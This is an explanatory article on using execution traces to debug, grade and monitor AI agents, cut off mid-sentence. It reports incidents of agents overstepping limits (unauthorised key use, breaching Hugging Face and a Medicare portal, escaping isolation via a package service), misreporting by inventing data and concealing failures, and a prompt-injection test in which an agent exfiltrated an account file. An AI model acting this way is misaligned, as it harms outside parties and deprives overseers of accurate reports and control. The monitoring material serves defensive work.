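# Using execution traces to debug, grade and supervise AI agents

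## What an execution trace is and why agents are debugged from it

An execution trace is the ordered record of one run of an AI agent. It contains the instructions the model received, the text it wrote, the tools it called and what those tools returned. An agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing a tool call and reading the result before choosing the next. Developers read traces to find out why a run went wrong, evaluators read them to grade runs, and operators use them to watch an agent while it works. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, and some developers say "agent log".

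### The agent loop and its record

The model runs in a loop controlled by ordinary software, which developers call a harness or scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

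A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. A step is one model output, the tool call it makes and the result of that call. In the following invented run, a user has asked an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Rome to Oslo on 3 May and to pay with a stored card.

| Step | Text the model wrote | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the direct flights on 3 May. | search_flights: Rome, Oslo, 3 May, direct only | 09:10 for €142; 17:45 for €118 |
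| 2 | The 17:45 is cheaper, so I will hold a seat. | hold_seat: 17:45 flight | Hold H20, valid for 30 minutes |
| 3 | Now I will pay for the hold. | pay: H20, stored card, expiry 08/28 | Error: expiry date missing |
| 4 | The payment failed. I will try again. | pay: H20, stored card, expiry 08/28 | Error: expiry date missing |
| 5 | Your 17:45 flight to Oslo is booked. | none | none (the run ends) |

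The model's text in steps 1 to 4 is its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Step 5 contains only the answer.

Tracing software usually stores a run in smaller units called spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, linked to the operation that started it. If the software creates a span for each model call and tool call, plus a parent span for the whole run, the Oslo run produces ten spans: five for model calls, four for tool calls and the parent.

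Real traces are much longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agents fixing issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. The trace of a long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of which are irrelevant to any given failure.

Much of this record exists whether or not anyone plans to read it, because the harness needs it to keep the run going. Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. In the Oslo run, the prompt for step 5 would contain steps 1 to 4 in full. (When a conversation nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and after that the prompt no longer matches the full history.) A developer can therefore often recover exactly what the model was given when it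 made a bad choice, which is rarely possible with a human decision.

### Where tracing comes from

Programmers traced their software long before AI agents existed. Traditional software tracing records what a program does as it runs, in enough detail for a programmer to work out where it went wrong. Distributed tracing extends this to a request that passes through many programs on many machines.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains why Google needed a tracing system. A single web search could go out to hundreds of servers, each searching its own piece of the index, and to separate systems for advertisements, spelling, images and news. An engineer who saw that searches had become slow might not know which service was at fault, because different teams built the services and changed them from week to week. Dapper,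 like the earlier research systems Magpie and X-Trace, tagged each record with an identifier for the request that produced it. It also recorded an identifier for each span (a unit of work within the request) and for the span's parent, so an engineer could rebuild the whole request as a tree.

This design is still used in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing project. Its *Traces* documentation defines a trace by the same shared identifier and parent links, and the project now also has conventions for agent spans.

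Agents changed the content of traces. For privacy, Dapper stored the names and timings of remote procedure calls, but none of the data passed between services unless a developer chose to add it. Google also found that sampling one request in thousands was enough for many purposes. Both choices suit an engineer looking for a slow service. They would be of little use to someone asking why a model announced a booking after two failed payments, because the answer, if there is one, is in the text exchanged during that particular run.

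### Chase's argument

Harrison Chase's *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do* (2026) gives the best-known argument for making execution traces central to an agent developer's work. His company, LangChain, sells a tracing product, LangSmith, which the article promotes at the end.

Chase compares agents with ordinary software. To learn what happens when a user submits a form, a programmer can read the function that checks the inputs, checks the user's identity, calls a service and deals with errors. The same input follows the same path each time. In Chase's sample agent, the code names a model, lists three tools, gives a one-line instruction and starts the run. The model decides at runtime which tool to call first and when to stop, and it may decide differently on the next run with the same input. A reader therefore needs the trace to learn what the agent did. Chase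 concludes that the trace takes over the code's role as documentation, and that programmers will use traces for the debugging, testing, performance work and monitoring they used to do on code.

His example is an agent that makes the same failed call five times before giving up. The retry code works as intended, but the model doesn't use the error message, and a developer discovers this only by seeing the same call repeated with the same parameters in the trace. Step 4 of the Oslo run is a small example of this fault. Step 5 is worse, and conventional monitoring would probably miss it. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, an operation that completes without a technical error keeps the default status, so a model call that produces a false confirmation has the same status as one that produces a true one.

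Huo and colleagues, who work at two universities in Singapore and at IBM, reach much the same position as the vendor from research on software testing, and they add two reasons. First, an agent's mistake can surface long after it happens. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and the final output gives little help in finding it. Second, traces are available for any agent, including those built on closed models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. However, this is a position article, and it asserts that many failures are visible only in the trace without counting them.

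### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument is sound for choices the model makes, so how far it applies depends on how many of the choices are the model's. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic distinguish workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of model calls and tool calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow's code still documents the sequence, and only the content of each model call is open. In *Building effective agents*, a note on their essay, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. A reader who applies Chase's slogan to a product that is mostly a workflow will look for many of its bugs in the wrong place.

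Even in a true agent, plenty can go wrong outside the model. In step 3 of the Oslo run, the model supplied an expiry date, but the payment tool reported it missing. The trace shows that the fault lies somewhere between the model's output and the payment service, but not what caused it. Someone has to read the parser's code to learn that it drops the date because it expects a four-digit year. Chase concedes that developers still debug tool calling, parsing and orchestration (the code that arranges the calls) in the usual way.

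Bolin gives an example from Codex. Its early support for MCP, a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, listed the tools in an inconsistent order. The model's provider can reuse earlier computation only if a new prompt begins exactly as the last one did, so the reordering prevented that reuse. The model's decisions did not cause the problem, which was fixed by changing the harness.

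Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With these bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the harness.

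Researchers have begun to study code-level faults in bulk. *When Agents Fail* (2026) draws on 951 posts about building agents, selected from 2,929 found by keyword search, and classifies the bugs in them by type, root cause, effect and component. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examines the symptoms and causes of bugs in the libraries developers use to build agents. Code-level faults are evidently common enough to study this way, but forum posts cannot show what share of all agent failures they make up, because developers post about problems they have noticed, and a poor choice by the model often raises no error.

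The word "documentation" is also a problem because a trace covers only one run, while code covers every input the program might receive. Chase's own premise is that the same input can lead to different behaviour, so a clean trace is weak evidence about the next run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Chase's answer is to look for patterns across many traces, which is reasonable but makes traces more like experimental data than a manual. Part of the manual also stays in the codebase, in the files where developers write the instructions and tool descriptions that steer the model's choices. Codex, for instance, ships with a separate instruction file for a given model. When developers find a bad decision in a trace, they often fix it by changing one of those files.

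Chase writes that traces document what an agent did "and why". The "why" is the weakest part of this claim. Traces are good evidence of what the agent did, since they reliably record which calls it made and what came back, but someone has to check the state of the world separately. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

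A trace contains only the model's own account of why it acted, and sometimes only part of that account. Bolin prints a fragment of a Codex trace in which a user has asked for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The fragment includes the command that displayed the file and its output, but the reasoning appears only as a short summary beside a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's servers can decrypt and the developer cannot read. Even with the full chain of thought, a developer could not determine whether the stated reason produced the action by reading the trace more closely.

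Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build this caution into a method. They break the user's goal into separate requirements and give each one three yes-or-no marks at every step:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own text or tool inputs support it
- whether anything the environment returned supports it

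Eight combinations are possible, and in four of them the agent's behaviour and the evidence disagree. For example, the Oslo flight must be paid for. After step 4 the agent writes the confirmation as if payment were settled, although its own text records a failure and the tool has returned only errors. Anyone can check this mismatch against the trace. Vineis and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not by itself establish that a tool failed or that the agent's information was wrong, and they cite earlier work warning that published chains of thought can create an "illusion of explainability". For the Oslo run, the method would establish that the confirmation had no support, but not why the model wrote it.

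### Debugging, grading and intervention

Knowing what the agent did and what information it had at the time is enough for most practical purposes, and three uses of traces depend on it. In debugging, a developer works back from the bad result to the step where the run went wrong. In the Oslo run, the developer would work back from the false confirmation to the pointless retry and then to the payment error, and continue the search in the code. Chase suggests loading the exact state before a bad decision into a test environment, changing the prompt or the context, and checking whether the model's decision improves.

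The same trace can be used to grade a run. A check of the airline's database would only mark the Oslo run as a failure. The trace also shows that the agent found the right flight and held a seat, and that a broken tool contributed to what followed. OpenAI's *Trace grading* argues for scoring traces because they give evaluators more information than black-box tests about why an agent succeeds or fails. Traces are also used to check the graders. Anthropic's staff regularly read them to see whether a failed run reflects a real mistake by the agent or a valid solution that the grader rejected.

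The third use is intervention, in which a person or program reads the trace during the run and steps in. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls and on repeated failed steps, followed by a recovery attempt, such as giving the agent corrective guidance or restarting it from the point of the fault. A rule that paused any agent after two identical failed calls would have stopped the Oslo run at step 4, before the user read that the flight was booked. Such a rule works only if the trace arrives in time. Dapper, which Google built for engineers studying problems afterwards, typically took up to 15 seconds to deliver its data and sometimes took hours, by which time an agent could easily have taken its next step.

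## Choosing between traces, logs, error trackers and notifications

Besides traces, teams that run agents usually keep three kinds of records that predate agents. A log is a file to which a program adds a line at points its programmer chose, such as the end of a request. An error tracker collects a program's exceptions (signals that it could not carry out an instruction) and groups similar ones. A notification is a message sent to a person when a run ends, fails or meets a preset condition.

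Someone has to decide in advance what goes into a log, an error tracker or a notification. The harness adds to a trace at every step, whether or not anything looks wrong, so a trace can help with failures nobody foresaw. Recording every step also makes traces bulky and slow to read.

| | Log | Error tracker | Notification | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | The program reaches a point its programmer chose | The program raises an exception | A run ends, fails or meets a preset condition | Every model call and tool call |
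| What it contains | Time, operation, status, often duration | Type of error, place in the code, number of occurrences | A sentence or two, perhaps a link | Instructions, model text, tool calls with their arguments, results |
| When it reaches a person | When someone searches it | Soon after the error, if someone has set up alerts | At once, if the recipient is looking | When someone opens the run or a monitor flags it |
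| Main cost | Storage and time spent searching | Setup and attention to trivial errors | Attention | Storage, privacy risk and reading time |
| What it misses | Whatever nobody chose to write down | Wrong actions that raise no exception | Everything behind the message | Effects outside the run; false data in a normal-looking result |

The boundary between logs and traces is partly a matter of habit. Sierra's *Agent Traces*, a product announcement from a company that sells customer-service agents, describes logs as containing only inputs and outputs, and traces as containing the path between them. But a developer who wrote every prompt, tool call and result to an ordinary log would have most of a trace, though without its structure. Huo and colleagues describe raw agent logs as flat text with no common standard, whereas failure-analysis tools need a standard format.

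### One failed refund in four records

Suppose a customer asks a support agent to refund order 48127. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. It swaps two digits and looks up order 48172. No such order exists, so the order service returns a normal response with the text "not found". The agent makes the same call four more times and gets the same response. Then it tells the customer that the refund has been made.

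The order service's log has five lines:

```
14:02:11  GET /orders/48172  200  38 ms
14:02:15  GET /orders/48172  200  35 ms
14:02:19  GET /orders/48172  200  36 ms
14:02:24  GET /orders/48172  200  35 ms
14:02:28  GET /orders/48172  200  37 ms
```

The code 200 correctly indicates that the service handled the request normally. Programs that wait for an order to change routinely request it over and over, so seeing five requests for the same order in 17 seconds doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. The log doesn't include the customer's message, so nobody could tell from the log that the number is wrong.

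The error tracker has no entry for this run because no program raised an exception. A developer could make the lookup tool raise one for every missing order. The tracker would then catch this run, but it would also fill up with entries for customers' mistyped order numbers, and staff would probably mute it.

The notification reads "Refund request completed".

The trace begins with the customer's message, which contains the right order number. It then shows the agent repeatedly looking up the same wrong number and getting "not found" each time. It contains no call to the refund tool, so a developer who opens it can see within a minute or so that the agent never attempted the refund.

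But nothing in the other three records gives anyone a reason to open this trace. The first sign of trouble may well be a second message from the customer, a week later, asking where the money is. A trace explains a suspected failure very well, but it alerts nobody unless a person or program reads it. Chase makes a similar point about measures of system health, which can show no errors while an agent succeeds at the wrong task, spends ten times what it should, or gives correct answers that help nobody.

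### Why "completed" needs checking

The harness sends the "completed" notification once the model returns its final message, without checking for a refund. The message to the customer is only the agent's claim, like the false confirmation in the Oslo run.

To find out whether the refund exists, a person or program has to query the payment system. The query should use the order number from the customer's request, not the one from the agent's tool calls. If order 48172 had existed and belonged to someone else, the agent might have refunded that order, and a check that reused the agent's number would have passed. The shop can then send "refund made" only when the payment system returns a matching record. Some benchmarks already assess the state an agent leaves a system in as well as its final output. Huo and colleagues give τ-bench and OSWorld as examples.

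Checking is harder when an agent's output is information. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents on 16 September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In one, a model had to find earnings figures for a county in California. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it used an exposed access key without authorisation, failed to retrieve the figures, invented some and presented them as data from the requested source. A completion message would have looked the same whether the figures were real or invented, so someone would have had to compare them with the source.

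Another of the six incidents concerned summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote during training to carry its own work forward. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes an agent that could not find some historical data. It proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected this kind of concealment in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training Sol, and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. These training rates don't measure how often a finished product conceals a failure, but they do show that an agent's account of its work can be wrong for reasons other than carelessness.

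### How common silent failures are

A traditional program often raises an exception where it fails. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can instead fail silently and go on to produce a wrong or unsafe result. *MAESTRO* (2026), which evaluates test runs of systems of several cooperating agents, classes about 75% of failures as silent semantic errors, which became apparent only when someone inspected the output, and about 25% as explicit failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces of test runs from seven agent frameworks on two security-focused datasets, or about one for every six traces. These failures include security omissions that later stages of the work carried forward.

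The first figure is a share of failures, while the second is a count compared with all the traces studied, including successful ones. Both depend on the tasks the researchers chose, and neither would be a sensible estimate for a shop's support agent.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows one personal assistant system in daily use, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results over messaging apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed but no automated indicator showed a problem. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of its code) and 827 other checks. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, with remarks such as "this digest looks shallow".

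The incidents include good examples of how each of the cheaper records fails:

- A component could not find a settings file and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It wrote a log line about the change, which nobody read.
- An evening digest failed two days running with the error "502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was an exhausted usage quota, but three programs in a row had each passed on less of the original message.
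- During a nine-hour outage, a filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, a second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was healthy.
- A new job never ran because someone had forgotten to add it to the scheduler. Its absence produced no log to search.

A trace would not have helped with the forgotten job either, since a run that never starts produces no trace. The fix was to compare the list of jobs that should exist with the jobs in the scheduler.

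Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the tests' failure to catch almost any of them is to be expected. The 70% is approximate, and Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves. Claude is the model that helped to build the system, and it also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages because each has a published account of its causes.

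Traces can also fail to reveal that an agent received false data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measures failures in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, where a response can look normal and still be wrong. A trace would record such a response accurately, but a developer reading it would have no more reason to doubt it than the agent did. In the refund example, the order service might have returned "not found" for a correct number because its index was out of date, and the trace would then show a sensible lookup followed by a false reply.

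In the same study, agents noticed warnings and reported lower confidence, but most still gave a number. When a short prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Only enforcement by the harness worked reliably across models.

### What the cheaper records do better

For crashes, timeouts and outages, an error tracker is usually the better tool. It can group a thousand copies of one crash into a single entry and alert a developer within minutes, while reading a thousand traces would take far longer. A trace may also lack the evidence needed to explain the failure. *MAESTRO* reports that exceptions and timeouts were hard to attribute after the run because signals from the running system were missing.

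In July 2026, an ordinary outage alerted OpenAI to a problem before its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had been exchanging messages through Artifactory, an internal service for software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first such messages were sent in May, and agents later compromised the service, which caused the outage in early July. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the outage prompted a security investigation and that staff locked the software down, although OpenAI did not yet understand the scale of the problem. Staff knew from the outage where to look, but they needed the agents' messages and reasoning to understand what the agents had been doing.

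Server logs can also record effects that a trace omits. Suppose the refund tool sends a payment but times out before the confirmation arrives. The trace records a timeout, and the refund appears only in the payment provider's log. An agent or developer who relied on the trace alone might send the money again.

Diagnosing Wu's longest incident, a backup that failed for 60 days, also depended on a log outside the agent system. Six explanations proved wrong before the operating system's audit log showed that a security rule had been blocking the backup job. The same rule had blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

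Outsiders sometimes have to investigate agents without access to the developer's traces. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent agent activity in public data from a web-address scanner and a Portuguese web archive. The researchers could identify requests and failed attacks from this data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) quotes their warning that the scanner data was incomplete. An agent could have succeeded through private scans or by another route.

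A good start for a team with a small budget is an error tracker for its services and a direct check on every action that moves money. Neither requires anyone to read an agent's text. Traces become worth their cost when those checks fail and nobody can tell why, which will happen early with an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Joining the records with shared identifiers

The records are much more useful together, and a developer can join them with little more than a shared identifier, like the one Dapper gave each request. The harness creates the identifier when a run starts and writes it into every span of the trace. It also sends the identifier with each tool call, so that the order service can add it to its log lines. The error tracker stores it with any exception, and the notification includes it in a link. Each tool call can also have its own identifier, which lets a developer match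 a log line to a particular step.

In the refund example, an engineer investigating the customer's complaint might search the order service's log for order 48127. The search would find nothing from this run, because the agent looked up 48172. A search by time would return every customer's requests from the same minute. With the run's identifier, the engineer could find just the run's five lookups, then search the payment system's log and see that it has no entry for the run.

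A missing entry is good evidence only if the payment system reliably records the identifier, which the shop can test with a refund it knows went through. The identifier can also be lost when one agent hands work to another, or when a request goes to an outside company that discards it. In the second case, the harness can store the outside company's transaction number in the trace. The shop also can't use the identifier to find a trace it has discarded, which can happen if it keeps only a sample.

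### How long failures have gone unnoticed

The silent failures in Wu's system lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. OpenAI disclosed similar delays in September. Mediafax reports that the invented county figures dated from 15 May and that OpenAI discovered the incident ten days later. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI found this 22 days later, on 9 August. These delays probably understate the problem because they exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet.

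The best-documented delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and apologises for its response. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, a task unrelated to security.

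Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The access took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

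OpenAI found the access in the stored record of the agent's runs, but only because it went back to look after the Hugging Face incident. The portal's own records did not alert its operators. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

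We know less about what the agent did than about when it did it. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything. When the article was published, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI's account also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Outsiders would need the trace and the portal's server log to settle such questions.

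Searching old traces is expensive at this scale. The week before the inquiry's hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its wider review, according to Information Age. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. No outsider has tested that claim, but a later case gives it some support. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September training run in which a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the model was still running. These are OpenAI's own figures for a case its monitor caught,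 so they don't show how many cases it misses.

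## Recording a run so that it can be examined later

A developer can only examine what someone decided in advance to record. The harness holds most of the material in memory while the agent works, but it disappears afterwards unless instrumentation (the code or system probes that write the trace) saves it. Whoever sets up the instrumentation decides where in the system to record, what to record, how to capture it, how much to keep and for how long.

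*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares 16 recording methods by where, what and how they record. Most of the 16 are research systems, so the comparison is weaker evidence about what companies record in their own products.

### Where to record

A method can record single calls to models and tools, the whole run that connects those calls, or the messages between agents. Suppose the shop in the refund example uses one agent to talk to the customer and a second to handle refunds. If the support agent swaps the digits of the order number in its handoff message, the refund agent will look up order 48172 as instructed, and a developer who reads only the refund agent's calls will find no mistake. To trace the error, the developer needs the handoff message and a record of which agent sent it and during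 which run.

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods record activity inside one agent extensively but record the links between agents less consistently. Without a link between them, a developer who has complete records of both agents still has to guess which handoff led to which lookup.

OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its hosted agent service, includes an example trace with the links in place. A main agent starts two subagents, which run a command and fetch documents. The trace contains 3 agent spans, 11 model calls and 10 tool calls. Each request to start a subagent appears as a tool call by the main agent, and the subagent's work appears as a branch beneath the main agent. The tree shows which agent did what, but only the timeline shows that the subagents worked at the same time, one for 24 seconds and the other for 21.

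### What to record

The survey's criteria cover five kinds of content:

- the identity and state of each agent
- the inputs and results of each operation
- measurements such as time, tokens and cost
- the model's reasoning
- the agent's permissions

Most methods record operational details such as inputs, results and timings, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that a program can usually observe the operational details directly, whereas reasoning has to be exposed and permissions have to be attached to the actions they governed.

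To check whether an agent was allowed to do what it did, a reviewer needs to know its permissions at the time of the run. If a support agent issues a €400 refund, the tool call looks the same whether the agent's limit was €100 or €500. The shop could look up the limit in its settings, but someone may have changed it since the run, so the trace should include the limit next to the call. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, which lists the project's standard fields for recording models and agents, has no field for permissions, so a developer would have to add one.

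Reasoning is harder to record because the developer depends on the model's provider to supply it. A provider may return only a summary, as in the Codex trace. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that a model reasoned at length without containing any of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help a developer, but the trace should label it as an inference made after the run.

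The survey's criteria don't cover versions, although a developer who wants to know why an agent behaves differently this month will look for them first. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that produced the response. In its examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the response model is `gpt-4-0613`. If a provider points the general name at a newer model, only the response field will show the change. The field for the provider's name is less reliable. Many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded name may differ from the actual provider.

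The instructions and tool descriptions need versions too, because developers often fix an agent's bad decision by editing them. OpenTelemetry recommends omitting the optional parts of tool definitions by default because the definitions can be large. A team can store each version of a description once and put its version number in every trace.

Even a large trace may lack the one field an investigation needs, and nobody can recover that field afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time and measuring which kinds of analysis get worse. They list this as future work, so for now developers have to use their judgement about what to record.

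### Code inside the agent or probes outside it

Most of the methods in the survey use code inside the agent program. A developer wraps each model call and tool call in a function that writes a span, or uses a framework that does so automatically. This code has direct access to the agent's name, the current step and the text of the messages, but it can break when the framework changes and can miss work that a tool starts outside the agent program. If an agent runs a shell command that launches a script, the code records the command and its output but may record nothing about the files the script opened.

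Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, put the probes at the program's boundary instead. They use eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside an operating system's kernel (its core). The method has three stages:

1. A probe copies the agent's messages to and from the model. The network traffic is encrypted, but the agent program has to pass readable text to an encryption library before sending it, and receives readable text back. AgentSight attaches its probe to the library's read and write functions.
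2. Other probes record when the agent program starts another program, opens a file or makes a network connection. They follow every program the agent starts, and every program those start in turn, while ignoring unrelated activity on the machine.
3. AgentSight links the messages to the actions. It checks whether the acting program descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the action. A second model then reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

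In one test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's README pointed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and ran a command, disguised as part of the build, that read a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. Logging code inside the agent would have recorded the disguised command, but not necessarily the file and the connection that the command opened.

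The probes added little running time. With Claude Code as the test agent, they increased the time needed to study a code repository by 3.4%, to complete a code-writing task by 4.9% and to compile the repository by 0.4%. The paper's headline figure, an overhead below 3%, is the average of these three. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the probes and three times without.

The links between messages and actions are less certain than Zheng and colleagues suggest. They write that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but closeness in time and matching words are only clues. If an agent writes a script that the operating system's scheduler runs an hour later, the action falls outside the time window, and the program that carries it out may not descend from the agent. The evaluation consists of three case studies and includes no count of missed or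 false links. The probes also record only what happens on the machine they run on. When an agent asks an outside company to make a payment, they can record the request but not what happens at the company.

Few methods in the survey combine internal code with outside probes. For the refund agent, which has two tools, internal code and the payment provider's log should be enough. An agent that can run any command on a machine is a much better candidate for combining internal code with outside probes.

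### One tool call as a span

Here is the refund agent's first lookup as a span. The names beginning with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry, and the values are invented.

```
name                         execute_tool lookup_order
trace_id                     7c1e
span_id                      b21f
parent_span_id               a904
start                        14:02:11.204
end                          14:02:11.247
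status                       unset
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             lookup_order
gen_ai.tool.type             function
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_01
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"order": "48172"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"text": "not found"}
```

The first seven lines could describe an operation in any traced program. The `gen_ai` lines add what a developer needs to understand an agent, especially the wrong order number in the arguments. The status is "unset", the default, because the tool returned normally.

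The parent, a904, is the span for the whole agent. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, recommends placing tool calls beside model calls under the agent's span, so the parent link doesn't identify the model call that requested the lookup. The call identifier, `call_01`, links the lookup to that model call because it also appears in the message where the model requested the tool.

These field names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for the generative-AI conventions, and Datadog's *Open Source Hub* dates the move to June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), the repository had no official release as of 21 August and still listed the conventions as "Development". OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes the conventions for chat calls as mature and only those for agents and tools as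 in development. But before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* listed the conventions for model calls as "Development" too.

The conventions have already renamed some fields. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a review by the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording libraries to keep producing the old names by default and to switch only when a user asks for the new ones. This protects dashboards that depend on the old names, but two agents in the same organization can then record their provider under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's runs without warning. A developer can reduce this problem by recording the version of the conventions in each trace and keeping the original record when converting it to newer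 names.

### Why a common format does not guarantee a common meaning

Even if every agent used the same field names, the same value could mean different things. In OpenTelemetry's example, an evaluation score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so OpenTelemetry provides a separate field for a label in words.

OpenAI's service has several traps of this kind for anyone who converts its traces:

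- The panel for a tool call has one part called "Call" and another called "Result". For a tool connected through MCP, the service stores the response under "Call" and can leave "Result" empty. A program that treats an empty result as a failure would flag successful calls.
- An agent span's duration includes the work of its subagents, but its token count does not. In the worked example, the main agent's span lasts 97 seconds, which is the time the whole turn took, but its 127,957 tokens are only about half of the session's 252,468.
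- A blank token count means that the number is unknown. A program that converts blanks to zeros would make some runs look free.
- A trace covers one turn, the cycle of work that follows a user's message. A question and its follow-up belong to the same session but produce separate traces.

An adapter, which translates one system's traces into another's format, has to account for all of this. Wang and colleagues found that adapters make records more uniform but not equivalent in meaning, because each adapter depends on rules written for a particular source. They propose agreements across frameworks on what basic terms such as "message", "delegation" and "parent" mean, with version numbers to track changes. Renaming can't settle whether "not found" is a successful lookup or a failed one, since one framework may return it as text and another may raise an exception. A developer comparing the two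 frameworks' failure rates would partly be comparing those conventions.

One way to test an adapter is to give it a few runs with known answers, such as a successful call, a failed call and a run with two subagents, and check its counts by hand.

### Keeping every input or only the additions

Traces grow quickly because a model receives the conversation so far at every step. In OpenAI's example, the three agents read 249,769 tokens and wrote only 2,699.

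Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The model's input is 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. Keeping every full input requires

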